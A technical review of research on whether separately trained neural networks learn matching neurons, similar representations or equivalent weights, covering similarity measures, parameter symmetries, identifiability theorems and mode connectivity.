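In the image classifiers that Li and colleagues trained, most first-layer neurons had a counterpart in a retrained copy, but few fourth-layer neurons did. The researchers also predicted each first-layer neuron from a weighted sum of the other network's first-layer neurons. The average error was 0.172 when most of the weights were zero and 0.170 when the sum could use every neuron. If the two networks' first layers differed by an arbitrary rotation, most neurons would have no single counterpart, and predicting each one would take nearly all the neurons in the other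 network's first layer.

In *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025) compared retrained copies of four convolutional image networks using a reordering of the neurons, an orthogonal map and an unrestricted linear map. On held-out images, the unrestricted map did only slightly better than the orthogonal one, and reordering did worse than both. They then randomly rotated one network's activations and matched the neurons again. For VGG19 trained on ImageNet, the matching scores ranged from 0.29 to 0.80 across layers before the rotation and from 0.17 to 0.56 after it. Neurons in these networks line up better than arbitrary directions do, but much of the matching score does not depend on the neuron axes.

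Agreement between networks also depends on the images. Kapoor and colleagues fitted orthogonal maps on 17 altered image sets, including sketches, silhouettes and photographs with inverted colours. Early layers agreed about as well as they did on ordinary photographs, but later layers agreed less, especially on the sets where the networks' accuracy was low.

Kapoor and colleagues found that random rotations made no difference to the matching scores in vision transformers. But they tested the residual stream, the vector that runs from block to block and to which each block adds its output. No ReLU or similar function acts on the individual entries of this vector, so there is less reason to expect them to match.

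Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, studied neurons inside the blocks, which do pass through such a function. They compared five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random starting weights, using 100 million tokens of text. For each neuron in one model, they found the highest correlation with any neuron in each of the other models, then subtracted the highest correlation found after randomly rotating that other model's neurons. They counted a neuron as universal if the difference averaged more than 0.5. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in the medium-sized model passed (about 1.3%), compared with about 4.2% in the small model.

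The threshold is strict, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that no cut-off is principled. A neuron with a best match of 0.8 would fail if the rotated neurons reached 0.4. Li and colleagues did not subtract a baseline, so their figures are not comparable. Still, clear one-to-one matches seem to be rare in GPT-2, even though the models had the same architecture and data.

The few universal neurons usually had an obvious role. One fires when the previous token contains a comma, and another lowers the probability of numbers that look like years. A later study of five GPT-2 models, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), found that over 80% of universal neurons stayed universal at later stages of training. Switching them off significantly raised the loss, so they contribute to the models' predictions.

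### Can a hard task determine the neurons?

In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove that linear agreement between networks can force their neurons to match. The theory is named after an earlier idea that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so networks that solve them should be more alike.

For relu networks, the proof relies on where each neuron bends, which is where its output changes from zero to a rising line. Suppose one network's neurons receive the sums x and y, and another's receive x + y and x − y. A linear map connects the two pairs. After relu, the first network's neurons bend where x = 0 or y = 0, and the second network's bend where x + y = 0 or x − y = 0. The next layer takes weighted sums of these outputs, which can cancel a bend but not move it. If the two networks' next layers also agree up to a linear map, and every neuron affects them, the bends must be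 in the same places in both networks. Each neuron's input to relu must then be a rescaled copy of one in the other network.

The theorem also covers layers in which only some neurons matter. If no network of this kind can solve the task with fewer than m of a layer's d neurons, then

share of neurons that match ≥ m/d

A task that requires 60 of 100 neurons therefore guarantees that at least 60% match.

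This theorem needs linear agreement at two adjacent layers, but a second theorem needs it at only one late layer. If the earlier layers have no redundant neurons, then the two models' neurons match in all of those layers, except for a vanishingly rare set of weights. The linear identifiability theorem could establish the agreement at the late layer for two models with equal output probabilities. If the agreement is only approximate, however, errors can grow with each layer back toward the input. If the bound on the error doubles at each layer, the bound on the squared error grows about a millionfold over ten layers.

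Yamins and Nayebi have not tested whether real networks have redundant neurons. They suspect that many layers use a sizable fraction of their neurons, partly because language models keep improving as they get larger. They suggest measuring this by removing neurons or retraining narrower networks.

For transformers, their theory predicts matching neurons inside the blocks but not in the residual stream. This would explain why Kapoor and colleagues found no shared axes in vision transformers. But Gurnee and colleagues found few matching neurons inside the blocks of GPT-2 models. This may be because GPT-2 has many redundant neurons, or because the models don't agree closely enough for the theorem to apply.

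The timing of agreement also casts doubt on the idea that hard tasks cause it. Kapoor and colleagues found that nearly all the agreement under orthogonal maps appeared during the first pass through the training data, well before accuracy peaked. They conclude that architecture and image statistics matter more than the final solution. The theorems could still be correct, since they concern trained networks, not the training process.

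### Neurons with one main job

Many researchers had given up on interpreting individual neurons because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Two groups challenged this view in late 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata treats the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation as separate "poles" and estimates that roughly 90% of the poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, and the percentage depends on what counts as one function.

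In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic studied both what makes neurons fire and what they add to a model's output. One neuron in a Llama model responds to two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool and one about the author of a Gospel. It promotes the word "John" in both cases, because the tool is called John the Ripper. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

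These findings suggest that neurons are a useful unit for describing one model, but they don't show that a second training run would produce the same neurons. In Cammarata's own image networks, one neuron in a small network covers many kinds of car, while larger networks have separate neurons for specific cars. These neurons are all easy to interpret, but they can't be matched one to one across networks. Networks of the same size might also divide a subject differently when retrained.

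There may also be many neurons to compare. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion to Cammarata's essay, describes neurons as sparse, meaning a model needs only a small share of them at a time. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested this in 23 open models by measuring how many neurons each needs per token to keep its predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons needed rose about twentyfold. Shone and Dunlap likewise found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

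### Different steps to the same answer

Networks can also reach the same answer through different computations. For example, two small networks can both compute "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. One network adds the activations of its two hidden neurons, while the other takes the activation of its first hidden neuron minus two times that of its second.

| Inputs (a, b) | XOR | First network: relu(a − b), relu(b − a) | Second network: relu(a + b), relu(a + b − 1) |
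|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (0, 1) | 1 | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (1, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) | (2, 1) |

The first network maps (0, 0) and (1, 1) to the same hidden vector, and the second does this for (0, 1) and (1, 0). Each network merges two inputs that the other keeps separate, so no map, linear or not, can turn either hidden layer into the other.

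A more demanding task could rule out one of these solutions, as Yamins and Nayebi's theory would suggest. For the inputs (0.5, 0.5), the first network outputs 0 and the second outputs 1, so at most one of them would be correct if the task also specified the right answer for such inputs.

Modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, also allows different methods. To add 3 and 5, a network can start at 3 and turn by five hours to reach 8. It can also take the midpoint of the positions of 3 and 5, which lies in the direction of 4, and double that angle to get 8. The midpoint method fails for opposite numbers such as 1 and 7, because their midpoint is the centre of the clock and has no direction, so a network that relies on this method needs another way to handle those pairs.

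Small trained networks do vary in this way. Zhong and colleagues showed in 2023 that networks can solve modular addition with different algorithms or a mixture of them. Chughtai and colleagues studied networks trained on group operations, a broader class that includes modular addition. Gurnee and colleagues cite that study as finding "mixed evidence" that networks learn the same mechanisms.

In the clock example, both methods start with the same positions and end with the same answer, so only a comparison of the steps in between could distinguish them. Turning always gives a point on the edge of the clock, whereas the midpoint's distance from the centre depends on how far apart the two numbers are. Sun and Toneva's linear comparison likewise distinguished the six algorithms they had built by hand. Linear agreement is therefore better evidence of a shared algorithm when it holds at many intermediate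 layers, though two networks could still compute the step between two matching layers differently.

### Easy features dominate similarity scores

A high similarity score in the middle of a network may not reflect the part of the computation that matters. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that learned to compute two unrelated properties of its input, one an easy, linear function and the other a highly nonlinear one. The network computed both perfectly on new inputs, but in the layer just before the output, the easy property accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for only about 5%.

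A high-variance signal can dominate CKA, as in the earlier example with eleven neurons. Suppose a network represents an easy property with a variance of 10 and an unrelated hard property with a variance of 1. Its CKA with a network that represents only the easy property is a nearly perfect 0.995, even though that network can't do the hard task at all. The original network's CKA with one that represents only the hard property is 0.10.

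Lampinen and colleagues saw the same pattern in trained networks when they used RSA, which compares networks by the distances between their representations of different inputs. Networks trained on both tasks looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy one. Networks trained only on the hard task did not look particularly similar even to one another.

They give two main reasons. First, networks tend to learn easy features first, and features learned earlier take up more of the variance. Training on the hard task first narrowed the gap. Second, hard features can have several representations that no linear map connects, as in the XOR example, so two networks may both compute a hard feature reliably but represent it differently, which lowers their similarity.

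The number of copies of each neuron can distort scores too. Yamins and Nayebi point out that two networks can have the same neurons but different numbers of copies, which lowers their CKA. If one network has two unrelated neurons of equal variance, and another has ten copies of the first and one of the second, their CKA is only 0.77. A linear fit between them has an R² of 1 in both directions, because a linear map can correct for the extra copies.

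### Do language models reason alike?

Models that share representations of a question may still reason about it differently. Usama and Chang (2026) investigated this in *Convergence Without Understanding*, using 16 language models and 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions. Most of their averages cover 14 of the models, which have 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They recorded each model's representations at the last token of the question, before the model began to answer.

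Usama and Chang divided each model's layers at the point where a linear classifier could first predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA between models was 0.875 in the layers before this point ("pre-decision") and 0.274 in those after it ("post-decision"). They conclude that models represent a question similarly but work out the answer differently.

The drop is weaker evidence for this than it seems. The model may not settle on an answer at the point where a classifier can predict success. When Usama and Chang grouped layers by depth alone, the average CKA was 0.944 in the middle layers and 0.917 in the deep ones, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274. They also report the drop only for CKA, so the later representations could still be close to linear transformations of one another. In GPT-2, Roeder and colleagues found the closest agreement between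 models at the last layer, using SVCCA. Murphy and Brostow's steering experiments also suggest the opposite, since agreement on how hidden layers affect the output rose towards the late layers.

Usama and Chang also found that untrained models were more alike than trained ones, with an average CKA of 0.864 compared with 0.612. Neighbour overlap showed the same pattern. They conclude that much of the similarity comes from the architecture, and that training makes models less alike. This is a good reason to include untrained networks in any comparison, but what untrained networks have in common may differ from what trained ones do. An untrained network can preserve simple properties of a text, such as its length or format, without representing its meaning. The 800 problems came from four data sets with different formats, so these properties could account for much of the similarity. Kapoor and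 colleagues found something comparable in image networks, where the earliest layers were already similar before training and sometimes slightly less so afterwards.

Models were also more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on problems that most got right (0.830). This does not fit the idea that models converge because they represent the world correctly. But the pattern varied by subject. It was clear for science and common misconceptions, almost absent for common sense, and reversed for mathematics, where the scores were 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed must work alike. They proposed this explanation after seeing the result. The small networks trained on modular addition also show that even simple arithmetic allows several methods.

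Finally, they tested whether models use the information they share. A classifier trained to predict one model's success from its representations predicted other models' success with 66% accuracy, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions the classifier used changed only 1.5% of answers in one test and 5.5% in another. However, a signal that predicts success may only reflect how hard a question looks, and a model could solve the problem without using it. A better test of shared reasoning would identify the intermediate results one model needs for its answer, then check whether changing the same results in another model has the same effect.

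## Why does agreement in representation say so little about the weights?

One weight matrix can absorb a linear map between two networks' representations, so the map alone implies nothing about the other layers, which can usually compute the same function with many different weights. Agreement in representation would imply agreement in weights under some theorems that recover a network's weights from the function it computes, but these theorems require an exact match on every input in some region. Trained networks match only approximately, on the inputs that researchers test.

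### Absorbing the map

Suppose the last step before the representation is a plain matrix multiplication, f(x) = Vh(x), where h(x) is the layer below. If a second network has f′(x) = Af(x), then

f′(x) = A(Vh(x)) = (AV)h(x)

We can therefore make the first network compute f′ by replacing V with AV, and keep its predictions the same by making the compensating change to the unembeddings. No other weights have to change.

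The equation only requires the second network to have some lower layers h′ and some matrix V′ with V′h′(x) = AVh(x), so h′ can differ from h. For example, if V = V′ = (1, 1), then h(x) = (x, 0) and h′(x) = (x − sin x, sin x) both give f(x) = x, although no linear map turns h into h′. The weights that compute h′ from the input are even less constrained.

The two networks may not even have comparable weights, since the theorem by Roeder and colleagues also covers networks with different architectures. One could be a transformer and the other an LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time.

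The absorption argument requires f to come from a plain matrix multiplication. If f comes straight out of relu, its entries can't be negative, so the network can't produce Af for most matrices A.

### A catalogue of parameter symmetries

Even networks with the same architecture and function can have different weights, as the two-neuron example showed. A parameter symmetry is a change to the weights that leaves the function unchanged. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the known symmetries. The first four rows of the table concern two neighbouring layers, W₂σ(W₁x), where σ is the activation function. Each neuron's bias changes along with its incoming weights.

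| Where | Change to the weights | Why the output stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Any ordinary hidden layer | W₁ → PW₁, W₂ → W₂P⁻¹, where P reorders neurons | σ treats every neuron alike |
| tanh layers | W₁ → DW₁, W₂ → W₂D, where D is diagonal with entries ±1 | tanh(−z) = −tanh(z) |
| relu layers | W₁ → CW₁, W₂ → W₂C⁻¹, where C is diagonal with positive entries | relu(cz) = c·relu(z) for c > 0 |
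| Layers with no activation function | W₁ → AW₁, W₂ → W₂A⁻¹, for any invertible A | A⁻¹A cancels |
| Attention: queries and keys | W_Q → W_Q S, W_K → W_K(S⁻¹)ᵀ, for any invertible S | Only W_Q W_Kᵀ matters |
| Attention: values and outputs | W_V → W_V T, W_O → T⁻¹W_O, for any invertible T | Only W_V W_O matters |
| A transformer's residual stream | Matrices that write to it gain a factor Q, matrices that read from it gain Q⁻¹ | Normalisation commutes with suitable rotations Q |

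A layer of 512 neurons has 512! orderings, or about 10¹¹⁶⁶, and each gives a different point in weight space that computes exactly the same function. With tanh, each neuron's sign can also be flipped, which multiplies the count by 2⁵¹², or about 10¹⁵⁴. The other symmetries in the table are continuous, so each network lies on a curve or a higher-dimensional surface of equivalent networks.

The attention symmetries arise because a head never uses its matrices separately. It multiplies the vector at position i by W_Q to get a query and the vector at position j by W_K to get a key, and the inner product of the two determines how much information moves from j to i:

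score = (xᵢW_Q)·(xⱼW_K) = xᵢW_Q W_Kᵀxⱼᵀ

Inserting an invertible matrix S and its inverse between W_Q and W_Kᵀ changes both matrices but not the score. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) derives the corresponding result for values and outputs, with a matrix T. The smallest GPT-2 has 144 heads with 64-dimensional queries, so S and T have 4,096 entries each. Across all heads, this gives about 1.2 million directions in which the weights can change without affecting the function, equal to about 1% of the model's parameter count.

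This list is complete for grouped-query attention, a common kind of attention in which several query matrices share one key matrix and one value matrix. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) proves that if the matrices have full rank and the heads attend differently, two such layers compute the same function only if invertible matrices like S and T turn one layer's weights into the other's, apart from the order of the heads.

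The way a model encodes word order can reduce the number of symmetries. Many recent models rotate each pair of query and key coordinates by an angle that depends on the token's position. S then has to commute with all these rotations, so it can only rotate and rescale each pair, and it has 64 free numbers per head instead of 4,096. The rotations don't affect the symmetry between values and outputs, because it acts after the model has computed the attention scores.

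All the blocks share the residual stream, so the same rotation must apply throughout the model. *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (2024) derives which rotations leave the model's output unchanged. Layer normalisation subtracts the average of a vector's entries, so the rotation must leave the all-ones vector in place. Most models also multiply each normalised coordinate by its own learned factor, so we must merge these factors into the next weight matrix before rotating. Because of such details, *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) treats symmetries that involve normalisation as approximate or dependent on the implementation, and bases its main evidence on exact symmetries.

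There may be symmetries that nobody has listed. According to *Your Query Is My Key* (2026), Wang and Wang have completely characterised the symmetries of standard transformers. But *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and colleagues, 2026) describes the existence and number of symmetries in most architectures as open questions, and introduces a method that searches for new ones automatically.

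### The role of the activation function

Most linear maps between hidden layers are not in the table, and Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, explain why. For a linear map of a hidden layer to be a weight symmetry, the next layer must be able to undo it and the layer itself must be able to produce it. Undoing an invertible map B is always possible, by replacing W₂ with W₂B⁻¹. Producing it is harder, because the incoming weights act before the activation function. There must be a matrix A such that

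σ(Az) = Bσ(z) for every z

Godfrey and colleagues worked out which matrices A satisfy this for some invertible B. With no activation function, every invertible matrix does. With relu, only reorderings combined with positive rescalings do. With GELU, a smooth relative of relu that GPT-2 uses, only reorderings do.

A quarter turn shows why rotations fail for relu. Relu turns both (0, 0) and (−1, −1) into (0, 0). A quarter turn before relu leaves the first vector where it is but moves the second to (1, −1), which relu turns into (1, 0). B would therefore have to send (0, 0) to both (0, 0) and (1, 0), which no matrix can do.

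The two kinds of freedom therefore differ greatly in size. In a layer of 512 neurons, an invertible linear map has 262,144 adjustable entries. The weight symmetries of a relu layer have only 512 adjustable scales and the ordering of the neurons, and those of a GELU layer have only the ordering. CCA scores don't change under any invertible linear map, so two hidden layers can have a perfect score even if no weight symmetry connects them. Conversely, changing W_Q and W_K by a matrix S leaves every vector in the residual stream unchanged, so comparing those vectors can't show that the weights differ.

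To test the theory, Godfrey and colleagues took a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 and applied either a random reordering with rescaling or a random rotation to one layer's incoming weights. They then froze that layer and those below it and retrained the layers above. As predicted, the network lost much less accuracy after the reordering and rescaling than after the rotation.

They also stitched together 32 pairs of separately trained networks. An unrestricted linear map between the two halves barely reduced accuracy. A map that could only reorder and rescale channels reduced it by less than about 10 percentage points at all but one layer, and did better than low-rank linear maps, even though those have more parameters. So ReLU's symmetries account for much of the difference between these networks' hidden layers, but an unrestricted map also corrects differences that reordering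 and rescaling can't.

*Symmetries of Neural Networks* (2023) raises a related worry about interpretability. If rotating a layer were a weight symmetry, a network with one neuron for a particular face would have exact equivalents in which no single neuron had that role, so finding such a neuron would be luck. This worry does not apply to relu layers, because their symmetries cannot mix neurons. Godfrey and colleagues found some evidence that this difference affects trained networks. When they rotated a layer of a ResNet-50, fewer of its directions matched recognisable concepts. In a version of the network without the relu after that layer, rotation did not reduce the number of matches, although there were far fewer even before rotation.

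### When the function determines the weights

A network's function can also determine its weights almost completely. Sussmann proved in 1992 that if a tanh network with one hidden layer computes a function that no smaller such network can, the function fixes its weights up to the order of the neurons and their signs. Fefferman and Markel extended this to deep tanh networks in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net from Its Output* (1993). Two such networks that have the same output for every input must also have the same number of layers and neurons.

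The theorem requires that no weight or bias is zero, that no two biases in a layer have the same size, and that the weights from one neuron to any two neurons in the next layer don't form a simple ratio. Randomly chosen weights almost always meet these conditions. Without the conditions, two neurons could have identical incoming weights and biases. The output would then depend only on the sum of their outgoing weights, so outgoing weights of 3 and 4 would give the same output as 2 and 5.

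Relu networks need a different argument. In *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks*, Phuong and Lampert (2020) use the bends that relu neurons make, which they call folds. Yamins and Nayebi later used these bends too. In a network with two inputs, each first-layer neuron makes a fold along the straight line where its incoming sum is zero. A fold along 2x + y = 4, for example, means the neuron's weights and bias are (2, 1) and −4, or some multiple of them. Folds made by neurons in later layers bend where they cross the folds of earlier layers.

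To recover the weights, we need to know which layer made each fold. First-layer folds are straight, but a later layer can make a straight fold too. The two can be told apart by the later folds that bend at them, and a fold from the last hidden layer has none. Phuong and Lampert construct a network in which each first-layer fold begins a chain of folds, each bending at the one before, that is long enough to rule out any other layer. This identifies the first layer's weights up to the order and scale of its neurons. Removing that layer and repeating the argument identifies the next layer's weights.

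Their result covers networks whose layers never get wider. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) extends it to every ReLU architecture with at least two inputs and at least two neurons in each hidden layer. Each of these architectures has a whole region of weight space in which the function determines the weights up to reordering and positive rescaling of the hidden neurons. Near any point in that region, the number of independent ways the function can vary equals the number of parameters minus the number of hidden neurons, because each hidden neuron can be rescaled without changing the function.

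Combined with the absorption argument, these theorems lead to a conclusion similar to Yamins and Nayebi's. If two relu networks have the same architecture and f′(x) = Af(x) holds exactly for every input, replacing V with AV makes the first network compute f′. If this modified network lies in a region where the function determines the weights, every hidden layer of the second network must be a reordered and rescaled copy of the corresponding layer in the first.

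### Where the premises fail

The theorems prove that identifiable relu networks exist, but not that training finds them. Phuong and Lampert construct a single example for each architecture. Grillo and Montúfar's identifiable networks fill a region, but some architectures also have another region where each network's weights can vary continuously without changing its function, in ways other than reordering and rescaling neurons. The networks in that other region are still minimal, meaning that removing any neuron would leave a network too small to represent the same function. In experiments by Grigsby and colleagues, cited in a survey by Zhao and colleagues, relu networks were less likely to have such hidden symmetries when their layers were wider and more likely when they were deeper.

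Many trained networks are probably not minimal. Developers usually give a network more neurons than its task requires, because larger networks are easier to train and often perform better. If a ReLU neuron is inactive on every input, its outgoing weights can take any value without affecting the network's output, and its incoming weights can change as long as the neuron stays inactive.

The match must also be exact. For example, two networks might each have a single input x and two hidden neurons, relu(x) and relu(x − 0.001), with output weights of 9 and 1 in the first network and 5 and 5 in the second. Their outputs never differ by more than 0.004, yet no reordering or rescaling brings the two sets of weights close together. An exact match would have forced the output weights to be equal. Phuong and Lampert treat whether similar functions have similar weights, known as inverse stability,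 as a separate question. Linear maps between trained language models, such as those Armstrong and colleagues fitted, are far from exact.

Finally, the functions must be equal on an entire region of input space. For an image network, such a region contains every small change to every pixel, including random noise that no photograph would show. But researchers compare networks on a finite set of natural inputs, which leaves the weights much more freedom.

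### Freedom on the inputs a network sees

Zhao and colleagues show by construction how large this freedom can be when there are few inputs. Suppose a hidden layer has more than k neurons, and k of them have linearly independent activations on k inputs. We can change all the other neurons' weights however we like, then restore the original outputs by solving k linear equations per output for new output weights on those k neurons. With 100 inputs and 512 neurons, this leaves 412 neurons free to have any weights, although the output for a 101st input would usually change.

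Real data sets contain far more inputs than a layer has neurons, but much of the freedom remains. Lanzillotta and Hofmann (*Flat oceans*, 2026) looked for weight changes that preserve a network's outputs on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. The network had three hidden layers of 128 relu neurons each. The simplest such change adds to a layer's weights a matrix N for which Nh(x) = 0 for every image x, where h(x) is the layer's input. If the corner pixels are black in every image, for example, the weights from those pixels can take any value.

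These simple changes made up only 0% to 7% of the dimensions of the second and third layers' weight spaces in accurate networks. Including other changes to a single layer raised the share to between 16% and 64%. Most of the additional freedom in the second layer, and much of it in the third, came from relu neurons activating on only some images. A neuron's incoming weights affect the output only on images that activate it, so they can change in any way that leaves its activation on those images the same.

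Unlike the simple changes, these have a limited range, because a large enough change will activate the neuron on new images. Still, in a network with 64 neurons per layer, the weights could typically move about 300 times as far along these directions as along random ones before the outputs changed noticeably. Handwritten digits are an easy data set, so the shares may be smaller on harder tasks.

Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond Structural Symmetries* that a symmetry can still hold on the data after researchers remove it from the architecture. Researchers can remove the freedom to reorder neurons by giving each neuron a different set of missing connections, or by fixing some of its weights at random values that training can't change. Swapping two neurons would then change the function on some inputs, but perhaps not on any in the data.

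In one example, every input has the form (a, εa, b, εb), where a and b vary and ε is a fixed number. One neuron is connected only to the first and fourth entries, and another only to the second and third. Both can recover a, the first with a weight of 1 and the second with a weight of 1/ε. If ε is 0.5, the second neuron's weight is only 2, so the two neurons are nearly interchangeable, but if ε is 0.01, the weight must be 100. Similarly, a neuron with no connection to one pixel of an image can often estimate that pixel's value from neighbouring pixels.

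Training tends to favour small weights, so Bürgin and colleagues measure how much the squared weights must grow for two neurons to exchange roles. When each neuron has large fixed random weights, this swap cost depends mainly on how far apart the two neurons' fixed weights are, counting only differences that the inputs can reveal. If the inputs vary in k dimensions and the layer has m neurons, the smallest such gap has a lower bound that grows roughly in proportion to

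√k · m^(−2/k)

For 64 neurons, this expression is about 0.02 when k is 2, 1 when k is 8 and 4.4 when k is 32. Many neurons are therefore almost interchangeable when the data are simple, but each becomes distinct when the data are more varied.

Bürgin and colleagues trained networks with 64 hidden neurons on artificial data and found the predicted pattern. They measured how much larger a network's weights would have to be for two neurons to swap roles while the network produced the same activations on its data. With fixed random weights and two-dimensional data, many pairs could still swap with little increase. With 32-dimensional data, no pair could, and separately trained networks were also much easier to merge. When the networks had missing connections but no fixed random weights, most swaps would have needed almost no increase or would have allowed smaller weights.

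## Do independently trained weights coincide once the symmetries are removed?

Independently trained weights do not, in general, coincide once the symmetries are removed. In some architectures, researchers can reorder or rotate one network's weights so that averaging them with another network's weights gives a working network. This shows at most that the two networks lie in the same region of low loss, not that their weights are equal. For large pretrained language models, even after this alignment, the averaged network loses much of what the originals could do.

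Huh and colleagues go further, remarking briefly that there is "ample evidence" that networks with the same architecture often converge to the same basin of weights, up to a reordering of the neurons, even from different random starts. But the works they cite support different claims. Nagarajan and Kolter compared networks that shared a starting point, and Garipov and colleagues found curved rather than straight paths between networks. For different random starts, Huh and colleagues rely on *Git Re-Basin*, whose clearest successes were with very wide networks.

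### The loss barrier

Let θ_A and θ_B be the weights of two networks with the same architecture, and let L be the loss. The loss barrier between them is

barrier = max over t of L((1 − t)θ_A + tθ_B) − [(1 − t)L(θ_A) + tL(θ_B)]

where t runs from 0 to 1. It measures how far the loss on the straight line between the networks rises above a weighted average of their own losses. If the barrier is close to zero, the networks are linearly mode connected.

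The two-neuron network and its swapped copy both compute x, so each has zero loss. If the inputs have an average square of 1 and the loss is the squared error, the loss is 0.56 a quarter of the way along the line between them and 1 at the midpoint. The barrier is therefore 1, but undoing the swap before interpolating reduces it to zero.

Two networks can also have different weights with almost no barrier between them. The earlier pair with hidden neurons relu(x) and relu(x − 0.001) is an example. Every network on the line between them computes nearly the same function, so the pair are at different points in the same basin.

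### Curved paths

In 2018, Garipov et al. and Draxler et al. found curves of almost constant loss connecting separately trained networks. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) studies such paths in generative and contrastive models, and notes that the loss is often much higher at the midpoint of the straight line between two networks.

A curved path is weak evidence that two networks have similar weights. Suppose we give the two-neuron network a third, unused neuron. We can then swap the first two without ever changing the output:

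1. Give the spare neuron the first neuron's input weight, then gradually move the first neuron's output weight to it.
2. The first neuron no longer affects the output, so change its input weight to match the second neuron's, then move the second neuron's output weight to it.
3. Change the second neuron's input weight to match the spare neuron's, then move the spare neuron's output weight to it.

Without the spare neuron, no such path exists. The first neuron's input weight would have to pass through zero on its way from 1 to −1, and at that point the one remaining neuron could not compute x for both positive and negative inputs. Şimşek and colleagues, cited in *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues, 2025), show more generally that if a network has no more neurons than it needs, adding one to each layer connects all its reordered copies.

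Zhao and colleagues also show that reordering neurons can help connect solutions by curved paths. In linear networks where an exact fit requires all l weight matrices to be invertible, the exact solutions form 2^(l−1) separate pieces, because a matrix's determinant cannot change sign without passing through zero, where the matrix stops being invertible. Swapping two neurons changes the sign of the determinant, so a suitable reordering can bring any two solutions into the same piece.

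Even after neurons are reordered to match, the loss can still rise along the straight path between two networks, because their weights can differ in scale. A ReLU neuron with input and output weights of 1 and 1 computes the same function as one with weights of 100 and 0.01. Averaging the weights gives 50.5 and 0.505, so the output is about 25.5 times as large as it should be. Zhao and colleagues derive cases where the barrier can be arbitrarily high, though training methods that penalise large weights discourage such extreme differences in scale.

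### Matching neurons

Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that reordering is enough for trained networks. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (Ito, Yamada and colleagues, 2025) restates the conjecture as the claim that if two networks are wide enough, then with high probability some reordering of one of them makes the barrier small. According to Zhao and colleagues, Ferbach and colleagues have proved linear connectivity for wide two-layer networks trained with SGD. For deeper networks, the evidence is experimental.

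Testing the conjecture requires finding a good reordering among an enormous number of candidates. *Git Re-Basin* does this by weight matching, which uses no data:

1. Start with the neurons of both networks in their existing order.
2. Choose a hidden layer and hold the order of all the other layers fixed.
3. For every pair of neurons, one from each network, add the inner product of their incoming weights to the inner product of their outgoing weights.
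4. Find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total, and reorder the second network's layer to match.
5. Repeat for the other layers until nothing changes.

In the two-neuron example, the correct pairs score 2 each and the wrong pairs score −2 each, so the procedure undoes the swap immediately. In a deep network, the best order for one layer depends on the order of the neighbouring layers, so the procedure has to go through the layers repeatedly. It always stops, but not necessarily at the best overall match.

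Weight matching brings the weights as close together as it can, since

‖θ_A − θ_B‖² = ‖θ_A‖² + ‖θ_B‖² − 2θ_A·θ_B

and reordering changes only the last term. Activation matching, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2015, instead pairs neurons whose activations correlate most strongly on a set of inputs.

The results depend heavily on width. Ito and colleagues report that on CIFAR-10, weight matching lowered the barrier sufficiently only after researchers made the image network ResNet-20 32 times as wide as usual and VGG-16 four times as wide. Multiplying every layer's width by 32 multiplies the number of weights by about a thousand. These successes fit the conjecture, which concerns wide networks, but they don't show that networks of ordinary width share a basin.

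### Why averaged activations shrink

Even well-matched neurons are not identical, and averaging them weakens their signal. Suppose two matched neurons have activations with a variance of 1 and a correlation of ρ. The average of the two activations has a variance of

(1 + ρ)/2

which is 0.7 if ρ is 0.4. If each of ten layers shrank the variance by this factor, only about 3% would remain. The later layers would then receive much weaker signals than either network's later layers had learned to use.

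In *REPAIR*, Jordan and colleagues called this variance collapse and proposed rescaling the hidden neurons after averaging the weights, to restore the variance of their activations. At the midpoint of the example above, this means multiplying by √(2/(1 + ρ)), or about 1.2. In *Sparse Training from Random Initialization*, Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025) combined this rescaling with activation matching and found lower barriers in wider versions of ResNet-20.

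The repair shows that part of the barrier comes from a problem of scale rather than from incompatible features. But the repaired network generally no longer lies on the straight line between the two original networks, so a low loss after the repair does not establish linear mode connectivity in the original sense.

### Rotating transformers into line

Transformers have symmetries beyond the reordering of neurons, including rotations of the residual stream. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) used these symmetries in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* to align small models trained from different random starts. They tested six-layer image models and six-layer language models with the GPT-2 design.

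The paper's most effective method, learned matching, starts from weight matching and then adjusts the alignment by gradient descent. At each step, it averages the weights of the first network and the realigned second one, computes the averaged network's loss on training data, and changes the alignment to lower that loss. The alignment never changes what either network computes.

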